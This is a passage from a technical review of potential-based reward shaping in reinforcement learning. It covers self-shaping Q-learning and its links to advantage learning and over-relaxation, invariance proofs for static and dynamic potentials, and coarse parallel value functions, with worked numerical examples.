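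Adamczyk and colleagues derive a form of this update for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. They describe the extra term as ℓ₂-regularisation of the advantage. Regularisation normally adds a penalty on large numbers and moves the parameters so as to reduce it. The last line of their derivation has the opposite sign for positive η:

+ κ A(s,a) ∇Q(s,a)

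Here ∇Q is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises Q(s,a). Suppose the best action is worth 0.5, another is worth 0.3, and η = 1. The worse action's advantage is −0.2, so the term contributes −0.1 and pushes that action's value further down. A penalty on the squared advantage would pull the value up towards 0.5. The term enlarges advantages when η is positive, and acts as a penalty only when η is between −1 and 0.

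Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) supplied the proof technique in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, which also gives an example of a real penalty. They prove that, after rescaling the rewards and the learning rate, TD(0) with a discount factor lowered from γₑ to γ makes the same updates as TD(0) with γₑ and a penalty of λV(s)². The strength λ is (γₑ − γ)/(2γ), so lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 gives λ = 0.05. Their update subtracts the gradient of the penalty, which shrinks the value estimates. In random 4 × 4 grids, this reduced the error of the estimates when the agent had little data. The advantage term of self-shaping works in the opposite direction, so that finding does not carry over to it.

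The TD error limits the enlargement by pulling the entry back. The two effects balance at the fixed point Q* − κV*, where every action gap has its original size. The rewards in the rearranged update are smaller by a factor of 1 + η, so ordinary learning would shrink the gaps by that factor. The extra term exactly restores them. The state values do shrink, so the gaps are larger relative to the values.

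This could help an agent whose errors grow with the size of its values. In state 1 of the corridor, V* is 0.729 and the action gap is 0.073. If each Q-value can be wrong by 5 percent of the state's value, two opposite errors add up to 0.073 and can make the actions look equal. At η = 1, the same percentage gives a combined error of 0.036, so moving forward still looks better. Self-shaping brings no such benefit if the absolute size of the errors doesn't depend on the scale of the values.

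### Advantage learning

The rearranged update already has a name. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, trace advantage learning to Baird (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning Through Gradient Descent*, and give it this target:

r + γV(s') − κ( V(s) − Q(s,a) )

Self-shaped Q-learning is therefore advantage learning with the coefficient κ = η/(1 + η), a reward of r/(1 + η) and a learning rate of α(1 + η). An η of 1 gives κ = 0.5, and an η of 9 gives κ = 0.9. Adamczyk and colleagues do not cite the work on advantage learning, but the equivalence follows from rearranging their derivation.

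Baird's original target, as Bellemare and colleagues give it, is even closer. For moves of unit duration it is

(1/K)[ r + γV(s') + (K − 1)V(s) ]

Setting K = 1/(1 + η) in Baird's target and replacing r by r/(1 + η) reproduces the self-shaping target exactly. Bellemare and colleagues preferred their own version because they believed that avoiding multiplication by 1/K made it more stable. The update at the state before the goal supports this belief. At η = 1, fully replacing the old estimate with Baird's target makes the value alternate between 1 and 0, while doing the same with the newer target gives 0.5 immediately.

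Their main theorem covers a whole family of update rules for full sweeps. A rule belongs to the family if the new entry is never higher than the ordinary Bellman target, and never lower than that target minus κ(V(s) − Q(s,a)), for some κ from 0 up to but not including 1. Every such rule has two properties:

- The state values converge to V*, and the entries of suboptimal actions end up below it.
- The final action gaps are at least as large as those of Q*.

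The proof does not require a contraction. If the agent is wrong about which action is best, a sweep may at first lower the true best action's entry, but the theorem shows that the entry eventually reaches V*. When several actions are equally good, the theorem guarantees this for only one of them.

Advantage learning belongs to the family. A full sweep of advantage learning, with rewards divided by 1 + η, is the same as a full sweep of self-shaping with a learning rate of 1/(1 + η). For every η ≥ 0, κ is below 1, so self-shaping with that learning rate converges whatever the discount factor. For example, at γ = 0.99 and η = 10, a learning rate of 1/11 is small enough for convergence, even though η is about 2,000 times the limit for a learning rate of 1. This result is for exact sweeps over a table and may not hold with neural networks.

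Bellemare and colleagues tested advantage learning on 60 Atari games by changing only the learning rule of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. They chose the coefficient using five of the games. In a version of the games that randomly repeated the previous action, they ran ten trials per game, training each agent for 100 million frames. Advantage learning scored significantly better than DQN in 37 games and significantly worse in one. In the original DQN setting, with 200 million frames and no random repeats, the median improvement across games was 8.4 percent and the average 27.0 percent.

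On one recorded episode of Space Invaders, the networks trained by advantage learning had larger action gaps and lower state values than DQN. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that larger gaps reduce a bias of Q-learning, which overestimates values because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. The bias is strongest when the estimates are close together.

These results make it plausible that the advantage term contributes to the benefit of self-shaping, but the two methods differed in practice. Bellemare and colleagues left the rewards and the learning rate unscaled. They also calculated the correction from the target network, a copy of the trained network that is updated only occasionally, and found that the current network gave worse results. Adamczyk and colleagues report that the current network gave better results for the self-shaping potential.

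### Over-relaxation

The self-shaping target also appears in work on speeding up numerical methods. Over-relaxation moves an estimate past its new target in the hope of arriving sooner. Kamanchi, Diddigi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning*, apply the idea to Q-learning with the target

w[ r + γV(s') ] + (1 − w)V(s)

With w = 1 + η, this becomes (1 + η)r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s), which is the self-shaping target with the reward multiplied by 1 + η. Because of this scaling, the state values converge to V* and the action gaps grow by a factor of w.

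Kamanchi and colleagues prove convergence for w between 0 and a limit that depends on how often an action leaves the agent where it is. Writing p for the smallest such probability over all states and actions, the limit is

w ≤ 1/(1 − γp)

In this range, each sweep multiplies the error by at most 1 − w + wγ, which is smaller than γ when w is above 1, so the theory predicts faster convergence. If every action has a probability of 0.5 of leaving the state unchanged and γ = 0.8, w can be as large as 1.67. At that value, η is 0.67, six times the limit of 0.111, and the factor falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

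The gain depends on those self-loops. When an action leads back to the same state, part of γ(1 + η)V(s') cancels −ηV(s), whereas Adamczyk and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which the two terms always add up. If even one action in one state has no chance of returning the agent to that state, p is zero and the limit is w = 1, which rules out any positive η. Adamczyk and colleagues' proof still allows a small positive η in that case, but it doesn't give a faster rate.

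An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot calculate the limit. *Double Successive Over-Relaxation Q-Learning with an Extension to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to remove this problem. Kamanchi and colleagues tested their method on 100 random tasks with ten states and five actions, all with the required self-loops, and report that it was faster than Q-learning. But they used the same learning rates for both methods, and a larger w also raises the effective learning rate for the greedy entries, so their comparison has the weakness described above for self-shaping.

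### The grid experiment

Adamczyk and colleagues tested self-shaping without neural networks on a 7 × 7 grid with sparse rewards and γ = 0.8. Starting from random tables, they applied full sweeps and counted the sweeps needed until no entry changed by more than one millionth. The count kept falling as η rose past the proven limit of 0.111 and was lowest at roughly three times that limit, where self-shaping needed about 20 percent fewer sweeps than ordinary updates. The researchers suggest that the proven range could be extended upwards, and loosely compare the effect to neural networks that train best at the edge of instability.

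Over-relaxation offers a simpler explanation. A full sweep has a learning rate of 1, so three times the limit means an effective learning rate of about 1.33. Suppose all estimates are too high by the same amount c, in a task whose runs never end. After one self-shaped sweep, the shared error is

γ(1 + η)c − ηc = ( γ − η(1 − γ) )c

With γ = 0.8, the factor falls from 0.8 without shaping to 0.733 at η = 1/3. Reducing the error to a millionth of its initial value then takes about 45 sweeps instead of 62, or 28 percent fewer. The observed reduction of 20 percent is of the same order, although errors on the grid also differ between cells.

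Errors that alternate between neighbouring states behave in the opposite way. In the loop of two states described earlier, the factor at η = 1/3 is 1.4, so the estimates diverge. Keeping η within the limit of 0.111 prevents divergence in such tasks, but a larger η can work in a grid whose best policy leads steadily to a goal. Goyal and Grand-Clement found a similar benefit in random tasks, where an effective learning rate of 1.1 took less computing time than ordinary sweeps, but a rate of 0.9 did not.

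The saving from a given multiple of the limit shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1. Adamczyk and colleagues report that the best η stayed at a similar position relative to the limit for other discount factors. At γ = 0.99, three times the limit is 0.015, so the calculation for a shared error gives a saving of 1.5 percent.

The experiment also measured when the values stopped changing, which may not be when the agent first acts well. An error that is the same in all states doesn't affect the differences between actions, so an advantage-based policy behaves the same before and after the sweeps that remove it. If self-shaping's 20 percent saving came mainly from removing such errors faster, the agent would not have found the best route to the goal any sooner.

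## Why a moving potential is not an initial Q-table, and when it still preserves the optimal policy

Wiewiora proved that shaping with a fixed potential is equivalent to choosing initial Q-values. One step of the proof fails when the potential changes during learning, so self-shaping is not just another way to choose the initial Q-table. Whether self-shaping preserves the optimal policy is a separate question that depends on which version of the potential the agent uses at each time step.

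### The proof for a fixed potential

Wiewiora compares two Q-learning agents. The shaped agent starts with some table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward on every move. The unshaped agent receives only the original rewards, but its table starts at Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). Let ΔQ(s,a) be the total change in an entry since the start. If both agents experience the same moves, ΔQ is always the same in the two tables.

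The proof is by induction. Before the first move, ΔQ is zero everywhere for both agents. Now suppose the two tables agree on ΔQ up to some move from s to s'. The shaped agent's TD error for that move is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ'[ Q₀(s',a') + ΔQ(s',a') ] − Q₀(s,a) − ΔQ(s,a)

and the unshaped agent's is

r + γ maxₐ'[ Q₀(s',a') + Φ(s') + ΔQ(s',a') ] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − ΔQ(s,a)

In the second line, Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so we can take it outside the maximum as γΦ(s'). The two errors are then identical, so both agents change the entry by the same amount, and ΔQ is still equal in the two tables after the move. This also holds for the last move of a run if the terminal potential is zero.

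The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. This difference doesn't affect an advantage-based policy, so both agents choose their next action with the same probabilities. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to SARSA and to versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces, which spread each TD error over recently visited states.

He concludes that, for agents that use a table, the designer should simply set the initial values. A static potential also has the same risks as a choice of initial values. When the agent must reach a goal, values that start too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while with values that start too high it grows only polynomially if the environment is deterministic.

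The proof requires a constant potential in the step that equates the two γΦ(s') terms. Φ(s') is the potential at the time of the move in the shaped agent's error, but in the unshaped agent's error it is the value the designer wrote into the Q-table before learning began.

### What happens when the potential changes

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, follow the same two agents after the potential of s' has changed. On the next move from s to s', the shaped agent's TD error contains the new potential, while the unshaped agent's table still contains the old one. The shaped agent's entry therefore changes by an additional

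αγ × (new Φ(s') − old Φ(s'))

Only the entry for the action taken receives this extra amount, so the two tables no longer differ by the same number for every action in s.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every potential starts at zero, so both agents begin with the same table. In state s, the entry for going left is 2 and the entry for going right is 0. Going right earns no reward and leads to s', where all entries are 0. Before either agent goes right, the potential of s' rises from 0 to 10. The shaped agent then goes right and receives a shaping reward of 9, which raises its entry for going right to 4.5. The unshaped agent makes the same move, and its entry stays at 0. If both agents now act greedily in state s, the shaped agent goes right and the unshaped agent goes left.

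If the potential of s' had been 10 from the start, the unshaped agent's table would have held 10 for every action in s', giving the move a target of 9. Both entries would then have risen to 4.5.

If the potential of s has also changed, the same algebra gives a mismatch of α × [γ × the change in Φ(s') − the change in Φ(s)]. If both potentials rise by 10, the shaped agent's entry ends up 0.5 lower than the unshaped agent's instead of 4.5 higher.

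Devlin and Kudenko argue that the disagreement is temporary for an agent learning alone, because both agents eventually learn an optimal policy under the usual conditions, though they may explore differently until then. When several agents learn together, different exploration can change the combination of policies they end up with.

### Updating the table along the way

The unshaped agent could try to match the shaped agent by resetting its Q-table to the new potential each time the potential changes. Devlin and Kudenko reject this because each reset erases everything the unshaped agent has learned from experience, while the shaped agent keeps what it has learned.

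A smaller correction does reproduce the shaped agent. Each time Φ(s) changes, the unshaped agent adds the change to every entry in s and leaves the rest of the table alone. In the example, it adds 10 to every entry in s', so the move to the right has a target of 9 and its entry rises to 4.5. But this agent alters its table throughout learning, and Devlin and Kudenko point out that such methods are no longer initialisation.

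Applied to self-shaping, the correction gives an exact description of the method without any shaping reward. Let Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + ηV(s) be the unshaped agent's table, and let Ṽ(s) be its highest entry in s, which equals (1 + η)V(s). The self-shaping TD error can then be written as

r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − ηV(s) − Q(s,a) = r + γṼ(s') − Q̃(s,a)

This is the ordinary Q-learning error with the original reward. The agent first adds α times this error to the entry for the action it took. If that changes V(s), the agent then adds η times the change to every entry for s.

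In state 4 of the corridor, with α = 0.1, η = 1 and a table of zeros, the first success raises the entry for moving forward to 0.1. The second step adds 0.1 to both entries, so moving forward has 0.2 and moving back has 0.1. An ordinary agent would have 0.1 and 0. The second step cannot change which action looks best in state 4, but it doubles the value that state 3 will bootstrap from. When self-shaping converges, this table converges to Q*. No initial table can contain the additions, because their size and timing depend on rewards the agent has not yet found.

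### Why no static potential matches self-shaping

Adamczyk and colleagues first suggest that self-shaping is equivalent to starting from a Q-table with every entry set to the potential at which self-shaping settles. They give this potential as V*/(1 + η), but their proof gives ηV*/(1 + η), and the two agree only at η = 1. They then reject this suggestion because Wiewiora's proof covers only static potentials, and they prove that no static potential gives the same updates as self-shaping.

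Their proof compares two successive full sweeps, numbered n and n + 1. Suppose some static potential Ψ gave the same values as self-shaping. The first sweep subtracts Ψ(s') when it computes the new value of s'. The second sweep discounts that value and adds γΨ(s') for the move into s', so the two terms cancel. With self-shaping, the first sweep subtracts η times the old value of s' and the second adds γη times the new one, which leaves

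γη[ V⁽ⁿ⁾(s') − V⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(s') ]

If the value of s' rises from 0.2 to 0.3 between sweeps, with γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the mismatch is 0.09. It disappears only when the values stop changing.

The final values lead to the same conclusion. An agent with a static potential Ψ ends with state values of V* − Ψ, and a self-shaped agent ends with V*/(1 + η), so Ψ could only be ηV*/(1 + η). In the corridor with η = 1, this potential would give the agent a shaping penalty of 0.077 for stepping back from state 2 on its first run. A self-shaped agent that starts with a table of zeros gets no shaping penalty for that step because its potential is still zero.

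Initializing the Q-table with the potential from the start of learning works no better. If the shaped agent's table starts at zero, that potential is also zero, so the matching agent is an ordinary unshaped one that starts with the same table. The shaped and unshaped agents' tables agree until after the first success. In the three-cell column, with α = 0.1 and η = 1, their entries for the middle cell differ by 0.009 after the second success. This difference is αγη times 0.1, the amount the bottom cell's value has risen since the start.

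### Recording the potential on arrival

Laud had argued that an agent cannot settle on a policy until its potential does. Devlin and Kudenko disagree, and give the potential a time stamp:

F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t)

Here t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t' is the time at which it arrives in s'. Suppose the middle cell of the column has a potential of 2 when the agent enters it, and the designer raises this to 5 before the agent leaves. The next shaping reward still subtracts 2.

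The telescoping sum then works as before. The move into the k-th state of a run adds γᵏΦ(sₖ,tₖ), and the move out of it subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀,t₀) remains, and it does not depend on what the agent does. Devlin and Kudenko conclude that the optimal action values of the shaped task are Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,t), so the best action in each state stays the same even if the potential never stops changing.

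Bahrpeyma's conditions for tasks that never end are a discount factor below 1 and potentials that stay within fixed bounds at all times. For tasks that end, a terminal potential of zero again suffices.

### Random potentials that never settle

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1 and the goal gave 100. They compared an unshaped Q-learning agent with two shaped ones:

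- The first drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each state it entered.
- The second drew it between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to reward moving away.

With γ = 1, the first agent's shaping reward for a single move could be anything from −50 to 50, which can be far larger in magnitude than the penalty for a step. They ran 1,000 episodes for each agent, reduced random exploration from 40 percent to zero over the first 500, and repeated the experiment 100 times. All three agents learned the 41-step route, but both shaped agents took longer than the unshaped one, and the agent with potentials between 0 and 50 was the slowest.

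The second experiment was a game for two agents with two actions each. The first agent's opening move led either to a safe reward of 5 or to a state where the agents earned 10 if they chose the same action and lost 10 if they chose different ones. Both the safe choice and successful coordination are Nash equilibria, since neither agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko again used random potentials, and one version favoured the state with the penalty. Unshaped agents learned to coordinate in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Shaped agents did so more often and never settled on the penalty. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to the change in exploration.

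These potentials never converge, but their averages stay constant. In the first maze condition, every state has an average potential of 25, so the shaping reward for moving between two ordinary states averages zero. In the second, a state's average potential is about half its distance from the goal, so a step away from the goal earns an average shaping reward of about 0.5. Over many visits, Q-learning averages out the random part, leaving roughly the effect of a static potential. The experiments show that the agent can tolerate a great deal of noise in its potential, but they do not test a potential that changes with the agent's own estimates.

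### What remains if both terms use the current potential

An agent that recalculates its potential during a run may apply the latest version to both terms. Let Φₖ be the version in force when the agent moves from sₖ to sₖ₊₁, so the shaping reward is γΦₖ(sₖ₊₁) − Φₖ(sₖ). The potential the agent gained on entering sₖ came from version k − 1, but the potential it gives up on leaving comes from version k. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the discounted total is

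−Φ₀(s₀) + Σₖ γᵏ[ Φₖ₋₁(sₖ) − Φₖ(sₖ) ], summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The sum adds up how much each visited state's potential changed between the agent's arrival and departure. If a state's potential rises while the agent is there, the agent loses more shaping reward on leaving than it gained on arriving. Because the sum depends on the agent's route, it can change which policy earns the most.

Suppose the agent can enter one of two rooms without reward, and its next move ends the run with a reward of 1 from the left room or 0.9 from the right. With γ = 0.9, the left route has a return of 0.9 and the right route 0.81. If the potential of the left room rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the agent is inside, the leftover term is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.18. This lowers the left route's return to 0.72, before adding the term −Φ₀(s₀) that both routes share, so the right route now looks better.

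The distortion is small when the potential changes slowly, and it vanishes only as the potential converges. If no state's potential changes by more than δ from one move to the next, the sum lies within γδ/(1 − γ) of zero. For δ = 0.001, this bound is 0.009 at γ = 0.9 and 0.099 at γ = 0.99.

Gradually reducing the strength of a fixed potential has the same effect. Bahrpeyma notes that multiplying the whole shaping reward by a changing weight w breaks the guarantee, and that the correct form is γwₖ₊₁Φ(s') − wₖΦ(s). If Φ is 10 in some region, the weight falls by 0.001 per move and γ = 0.99, the incorrect form gives the agent about 0.01 more reward than the correct form for every move it spends there. Over a long stay, the discounted total of this extra reward is about 0.99. The same caution applies to the schedules for η that Adamczyk and colleagues propose as future work.

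### An exact sum does not ensure learning

In tabular self-shaping, an agent that updates its table after every move changes only the value of the state it has just left. Unless the move returned the agent to that same state, the potential of its new state stays the same until the agent leaves it. In runs without such returns, the leftover sum is zero and the total is exactly what Devlin and Kudenko require, but the agent can still fail to learn the best action.

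A state with two actions that both end the run is enough to show this. Action a earns 1 and action b earns 0.8. The agent starts with a table of zeros, a learning rate of 1 and η = 1:

| Run | Action | V before the run | Shaped reward | Entries for a and b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | a | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 |

After the third run, the agent prefers b. In every run, the shaped return was the original return minus the starting potential, consistent with the theorem, but the starting potential was different each time. The entry for a comes from a run that began with a potential of 1, and the entry for b from one that began with a potential of 0. At any one moment, the same amount is subtracted for every action, but the table compares values from different moments. An ordinary Q-learning agent with the same learning rate would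 have the correct value for both actions after trying each once.

A smaller learning rate solves the problem here. If the agent keeps trying both actions at α = 0.1, the entries settle at 0.5 and 0.3, which gives the correct gap of 0.2.

### Potentials that depend on the learner

Bahrpeyma explains the limits of the 2012 theorem by what information the potential depends on. If the potential follows a schedule fixed in advance, adding time to the state gives a standard MDP again. The same approach works if the potential depends on a summary that itself evolves as a Markov process, such as a suitable record of visit counts.

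If the potential depends on the agent's value function, policy or stored experience, the same move from s to s' can earn different rewards depending on what the agent has learned. To restore the Markov property, the state must include all of that information. In the corridor, this means adding the eight Q-values to the agent's position, and with a neural network it means adding every parameter.

A policy for this larger process could choose moves partly for their effect on the Q-table. Bahrpeyma therefore concludes that an invariance result for the larger process does not establish invariance in the original task. This applies to self-shaping. He urges caution about such claims in general, noting that later work disproved a guarantee for potentials learned from advice.

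The telescoping identity still holds for any potential if the agent uses the value recorded on arrival. But the identity compares total returns, while a Q-table indexed only by state and action has to combine rewards computed under different potentials. The two-action example shows how this can mislead the agent.

Adamczyk and colleagues also point out that their self-shaping potential changes with each training update, whereas Devlin and Kudenko let the potential change with each step the agent takes in the environment. The self-shaping potential therefore stays fixed over all the steps between two updates. A run that fits entirely between two updates meets even the static theorem's conditions, but the values can still oscillate from one update to the next.

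### Reusing old experience

Deep reinforcement learning agents usually keep past moves in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so a single move can serve for training long after the potential has changed. Bahrpeyma distinguishes several ways of handling its shaping reward. Suppose the potentials of s and s' were 1 and 2 when the agent made the move and are now 3 and 5, with γ = 0.9:

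| Treatment of the stored move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Keep both original potentials | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Use the current potential for both | 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 |
| Keep the old potential for s, update it for s' | 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 |

The shaping terms no longer cancel if the reward uses the old potential for the state being left and the current potential for the state being entered. Suppose two states lead to each other, each with an old potential of 1 and a current potential of 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each move then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7, so going back and forth forever gives a discounted total of 17. This is the same problem as the circling bicycle. With the current potential in both terms, each move gives −0.3 and the total is −3, which is minus the potential of the starting state.

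Keeping both original potentials preserves the reward the agent received, and the terms still cancel along the original run. But a training sample contains moves from many runs and periods, so the agent fits one value function to rewards from many potentials.

When both terms use the current potential, every move sampled in that update is shaped by the same static potential. By the 1999 theorem, the task defined by this potential has the same optimal policy as the original task. The next update uses a slightly different potential, so the agent faces a series of tasks that share their optimal policies but have different optimal values. Bahrpeyma stresses that this differs from the process covered by Devlin and Kudenko's theorem and that it leaves the agent with a moving target.

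Self-shaped deep agents use the current potential for both terms of the shaping reward. Adamczyk and colleagues add this reward just before computing the training target, so both terms come from the same version of the network. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of these trade-offs in the literature he reviewed. Methods that train only on fresh experience avoid the problem of stored rewards, but their rewards still change as they learn.

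As a possible remedy, he suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and clearing or reweighting the stored moves each time. Self-shaping shows a risk in this. Suppose the agent freezes the potential at ηV, trains until it has solved the resulting task, and only then updates the potential. The new state values are

new V = V* − η × old V

With η = 0.5 and initial values of zero, the values become V*, then 0.5V*, then 0.75V*, and approach V*/1.5. With η = 1, they alternate between V* and zero. With η = 2, they become V*, −V*, 3V* and −5V*, and keep growing in magnitude. The greedy policy is optimal at the end of every stage because the potential is static within each stage. However, the values converge only if η is between −1 and 1.

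Real agents don't finish learning between updates, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that holding the potential fixed for longer can make self-shaping less stable. Bahrpeyma also suggests, without proof, taking the potential from the target network. Adamczyk and colleagues tried this option and got worse results.

### The guarantee that self-shaping does have

The guarantee for self-shaping comes instead from the contraction proof by Adamczyk and colleagues, which covers −1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The converged Q-values rank the actions in each state as Q* does, so the greedy policy is optimal. The proof uses the update rule directly and does not depend on the shaping rewards cancelling along a run.

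For the same range of η, a standard result about learning from noisy samples extends this to an agent that updates one entry at a time, provided it keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. The agent in the two-action example had an η outside this range and a learning rate that did not shrink suitably. The wider range of η from the comparison with advantage learning applies only to full sweeps with exact averages.

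Bahrpeyma nevertheless places self-shaping in his strongest class, which is for methods that preserve the optimal policy exactly. He explains that the label refers only to the form of the shaping reward, and does not guarantee that the agent's updates converge or that a deep learning system with a replay buffer meets the theorem's conditions.

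## Potentials taken from a second value function learned in parallel

The agent trains a second value function, W, on the original rewards and uses W(s) as the potential for the Q-values that select actions. The shaping reward γW(s') − W(s) is used to update the Q-values but not W, which breaks the feedback loop of self-shaping.

### Where the two designs end up

Suppose full sweeps update both functions, and W uses the ordinary Bellman target. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in W by at most γ, so W converges to V*. If the largest errors in W and in the Q-values are currently w and q, the error in the Q-values after the next sweep is at most

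γq + (1 + γ)w

Since w shrinks to zero, q does too, and the Q-values converge to the advantages, Q* − V*. This holds for every discount factor below 1. Multiplying the potential by any constant η only changes the limit to Q* − ηV*.

| | Self-shaping, η = 1 | Parallel value potential |
|---|---|---|
| Final potential | V*/2 | V* |
| Final state values | V*/2 | 0 |
| Final shaping penalty in the corridor for stepping back from state 2 | −0.077 | −0.154 |
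| Proven upper limit on η for full sweeps at γ = 0.99 | 0.005 | none |
| Functions to train | one | two |

The Q-values still influence W indirectly, because they determine which states the agent visits. Many methods also train W to estimate the value of the agent's current policy, so W can approach V* only as that policy becomes optimal.

### A copy adds little

By the time the second value function W is accurate, the agent has enough experience to learn good Q-values without it. A potential can therefore speed up learning only if it is useful before then, which rules out a W learned by an exact copy of the agent's own learner.

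In the three-cell column, if W comes from a second Q-table with the same learning rate of 0.1, the second success raises the shaped entry for the middle cell to 0.018, the same value as in self-shaping with η = 1. The top cell still has no value, because the reward moves back through the second table no faster than through the agent's own.

The copy also makes the agent learn a value it must later unlearn. The best action's advantage is zero, but the shaped entry for the bottom cell rises from 0.1 to 0.18 and 0.243 over the first three successes, peaks at 0.39 after about ten, and then falls back towards zero.

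The usual way to make W learn faster than the Q-values is to make it coarser. In *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Shaping and Mixed Resolution Function Approximation*, Grześ and Kudenko (2009) explain that a more expressive representation can fit the values more closely but needs more training data, because there are more candidate solutions to choose between.

### Coarse blocks and fine cells

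Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, divide a continuous task into small cells for the Q-values and larger blocks for the potential. Each block z has a single value V(z), initially zero. When the agent leaves a block or receives a reward, it updates

V(z) ← V(z) + α[ r + γᵗV(z') − V(z) ]

where t is the number of moves since the last such update. It then adds γV(z') − V(z) to the reward for the fine learner, which uses SARSA. They call the combination SARSA-RS.

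Suppose a corridor of fifty states is divided into blocks of ten, and the agent walks straight to the goal on every run after the first. The first success gives the last block a value, so on the second run the agent earns a shaping reward for stepping from state 40 into that block. The agent's table entry for this step rises on the second success, whereas an unshaped agent's would first rise on the eleventh. The step from state 10 into the next block gains value on the fifth success instead of the forty-first. Inside a block, the potential doesn't guide the agent, because every move that stays there changes the reward by the same amount, (γ − 1)V(z).

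They tested SARSA-RS on Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Reaching the top of the right hill earned 1 and the top of the left hill −1. They used three resolutions, with blocks of 4, 8 and 20 cells, and averaged ten runs. The table compares total rewards at the point where plain SARSA had collected 1,500:

| Fine cells | Episodes | SARSA | SARSA-RS |
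|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 1,600 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

As the grid becomes finer, the ratio of the shaped agent's average reward per episode to the unshaped agent's grows from 1.7 to 4.8. The shaped agent's average falls from 0.25 to 0.15, while the unshaped agent's falls from 0.15 to 0.03. One would expect this if the coarse table propagates the reward across distances that the fine table covers slowly. However, every learner had a learning rate of 0.1, so some of the gain may come from larger early updates, as in the example with the copy.

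The coarse learner in this test ignored negative rewards, so its values could not converge to V* even with very small blocks. The printed algorithm also updates V(z) just before subtracting it, so the shaping terms do not cancel exactly until V stops changing.

### The same idea with tile coding

In *Learning Potential for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning with Tile Coding* (2008), Grześ and Kudenko used overlapping grids instead of separate cells. Tile coding lays several slightly shifted grids over the state space and adds up one learned number from each grid to get a state's value. Updating the value of one state therefore also changes the values of nearby states. They used small tiles for the Q-values and larger ones for the potential.

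They divided the coarse learner's rewards by 10 to keep the shaping small compared with the real reward. Even a perfect coarse learner would then give a potential of only a tenth of the policy's value, so the shaped Q-values would stay far from pure advantages.

This version records each state's potential when the agent arrives there, as the 2012 invariance theorem requires. It gives no shaping reward on the last move of a run, a choice Grześ later rejected, so some potential is left in the total reward. In Mountain Car this remainder is at most about 0.1, which is too small to make the left hill look better than the right.

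Averaged over 30 runs, shaping improved learning in Mountain Car, both with and without eligibility traces. The results in the other two tasks are more informative about where the gain comes from:

- In Car Parking, shaping gave steadier results but no faster learning in the original task. After they doubled the size of the area, it did speed up learning.
- In Boat, an agent steers across a river with a strong current to a narrow quay. Shaping helped with 5 steering directions, helped more with 20 and most with 40.

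Grześ and Kudenko explain the first result by the car's starting position, which in the original task is so close to the goal that knowing the goal's direction helps little. But the two value functions also had the same resolution in that task, with 5 × 5 × 5 tiles in each grid. For the larger area, Grześ and Kudenko gave the Q-values 10 × 10 × 10 tiles and left the potential at 5 × 5 × 5. The failure fits the idea that a parallel function must be coarser, but distance and relative resolution changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

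In Boat, a parallel function can learn faster for another reason. A state value improves whichever action the agent takes, while each Q-value improves mainly when the agent takes that action. With 40 directions, each state value can therefore be learned from far more experience than each Q-value. The shaped agent with 40 directions initially learned about as fast as an unshaped agent with 5, and eventually did better. The shaped and unshaped curves moved closer together late in training, and Grześ and Kudenko suggest switching the shaping off at some point.

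### When the coarse learner is the slower one

When a neural network learns the Q-values, the coarse table that should guide them can become the slower learner. Burden and Kudenko (2020) combined the coarse table with DQN in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*. DQN's network spreads what it learns from one state to many others, while the agent must visit each coarse block several times before the table has an accurate value for it. The table's potential helped mildly in Catcher, a game of catching falling squares, and in Puddle World, where the agent crosses a plane with a puddle. It slowed learning somewhat in Mountain Car.

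Their remedy is to explore first and build a simple model of which blocks lead to which. The agent can add a transition after seeing it once. An exact planning method then computes the value of each block. In two of the three tasks, each transition carried a penalty of 1, so a block's value reflected its distance from a known goal. The agent then starts training with these values as a fixed potential.

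This method beat both plain DQN and the learned coarse table in all three tasks. Burden and Kudenko plotted the scores against computing time, and exploration takes little of it because the network isn't training. But in Mountain Car the agent explored for 500 episodes before training for another 500, so the advantage is less clear if experience is hard to collect. The designer also has to identify the goal.

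In 2010, Grześ and Kudenko tested a second algorithm that also relies on knowledge about the task. It extends R-max, which builds a model of the environment and treats anything it has rarely tried as leading to the highest possible reward. The potential came from another model, in which the maze initially had no walls and every move went as intended. Its values were therefore optimistic, as R-max requires. Over 30 runs, this initial potential worked as well as a hand-written distance to the goal, and correcting the model with experience worked better still. The initial potential was useful before the agent had learned anything because it was based on the location of the goal and the normal effect of each action.

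### Values for stages of a run

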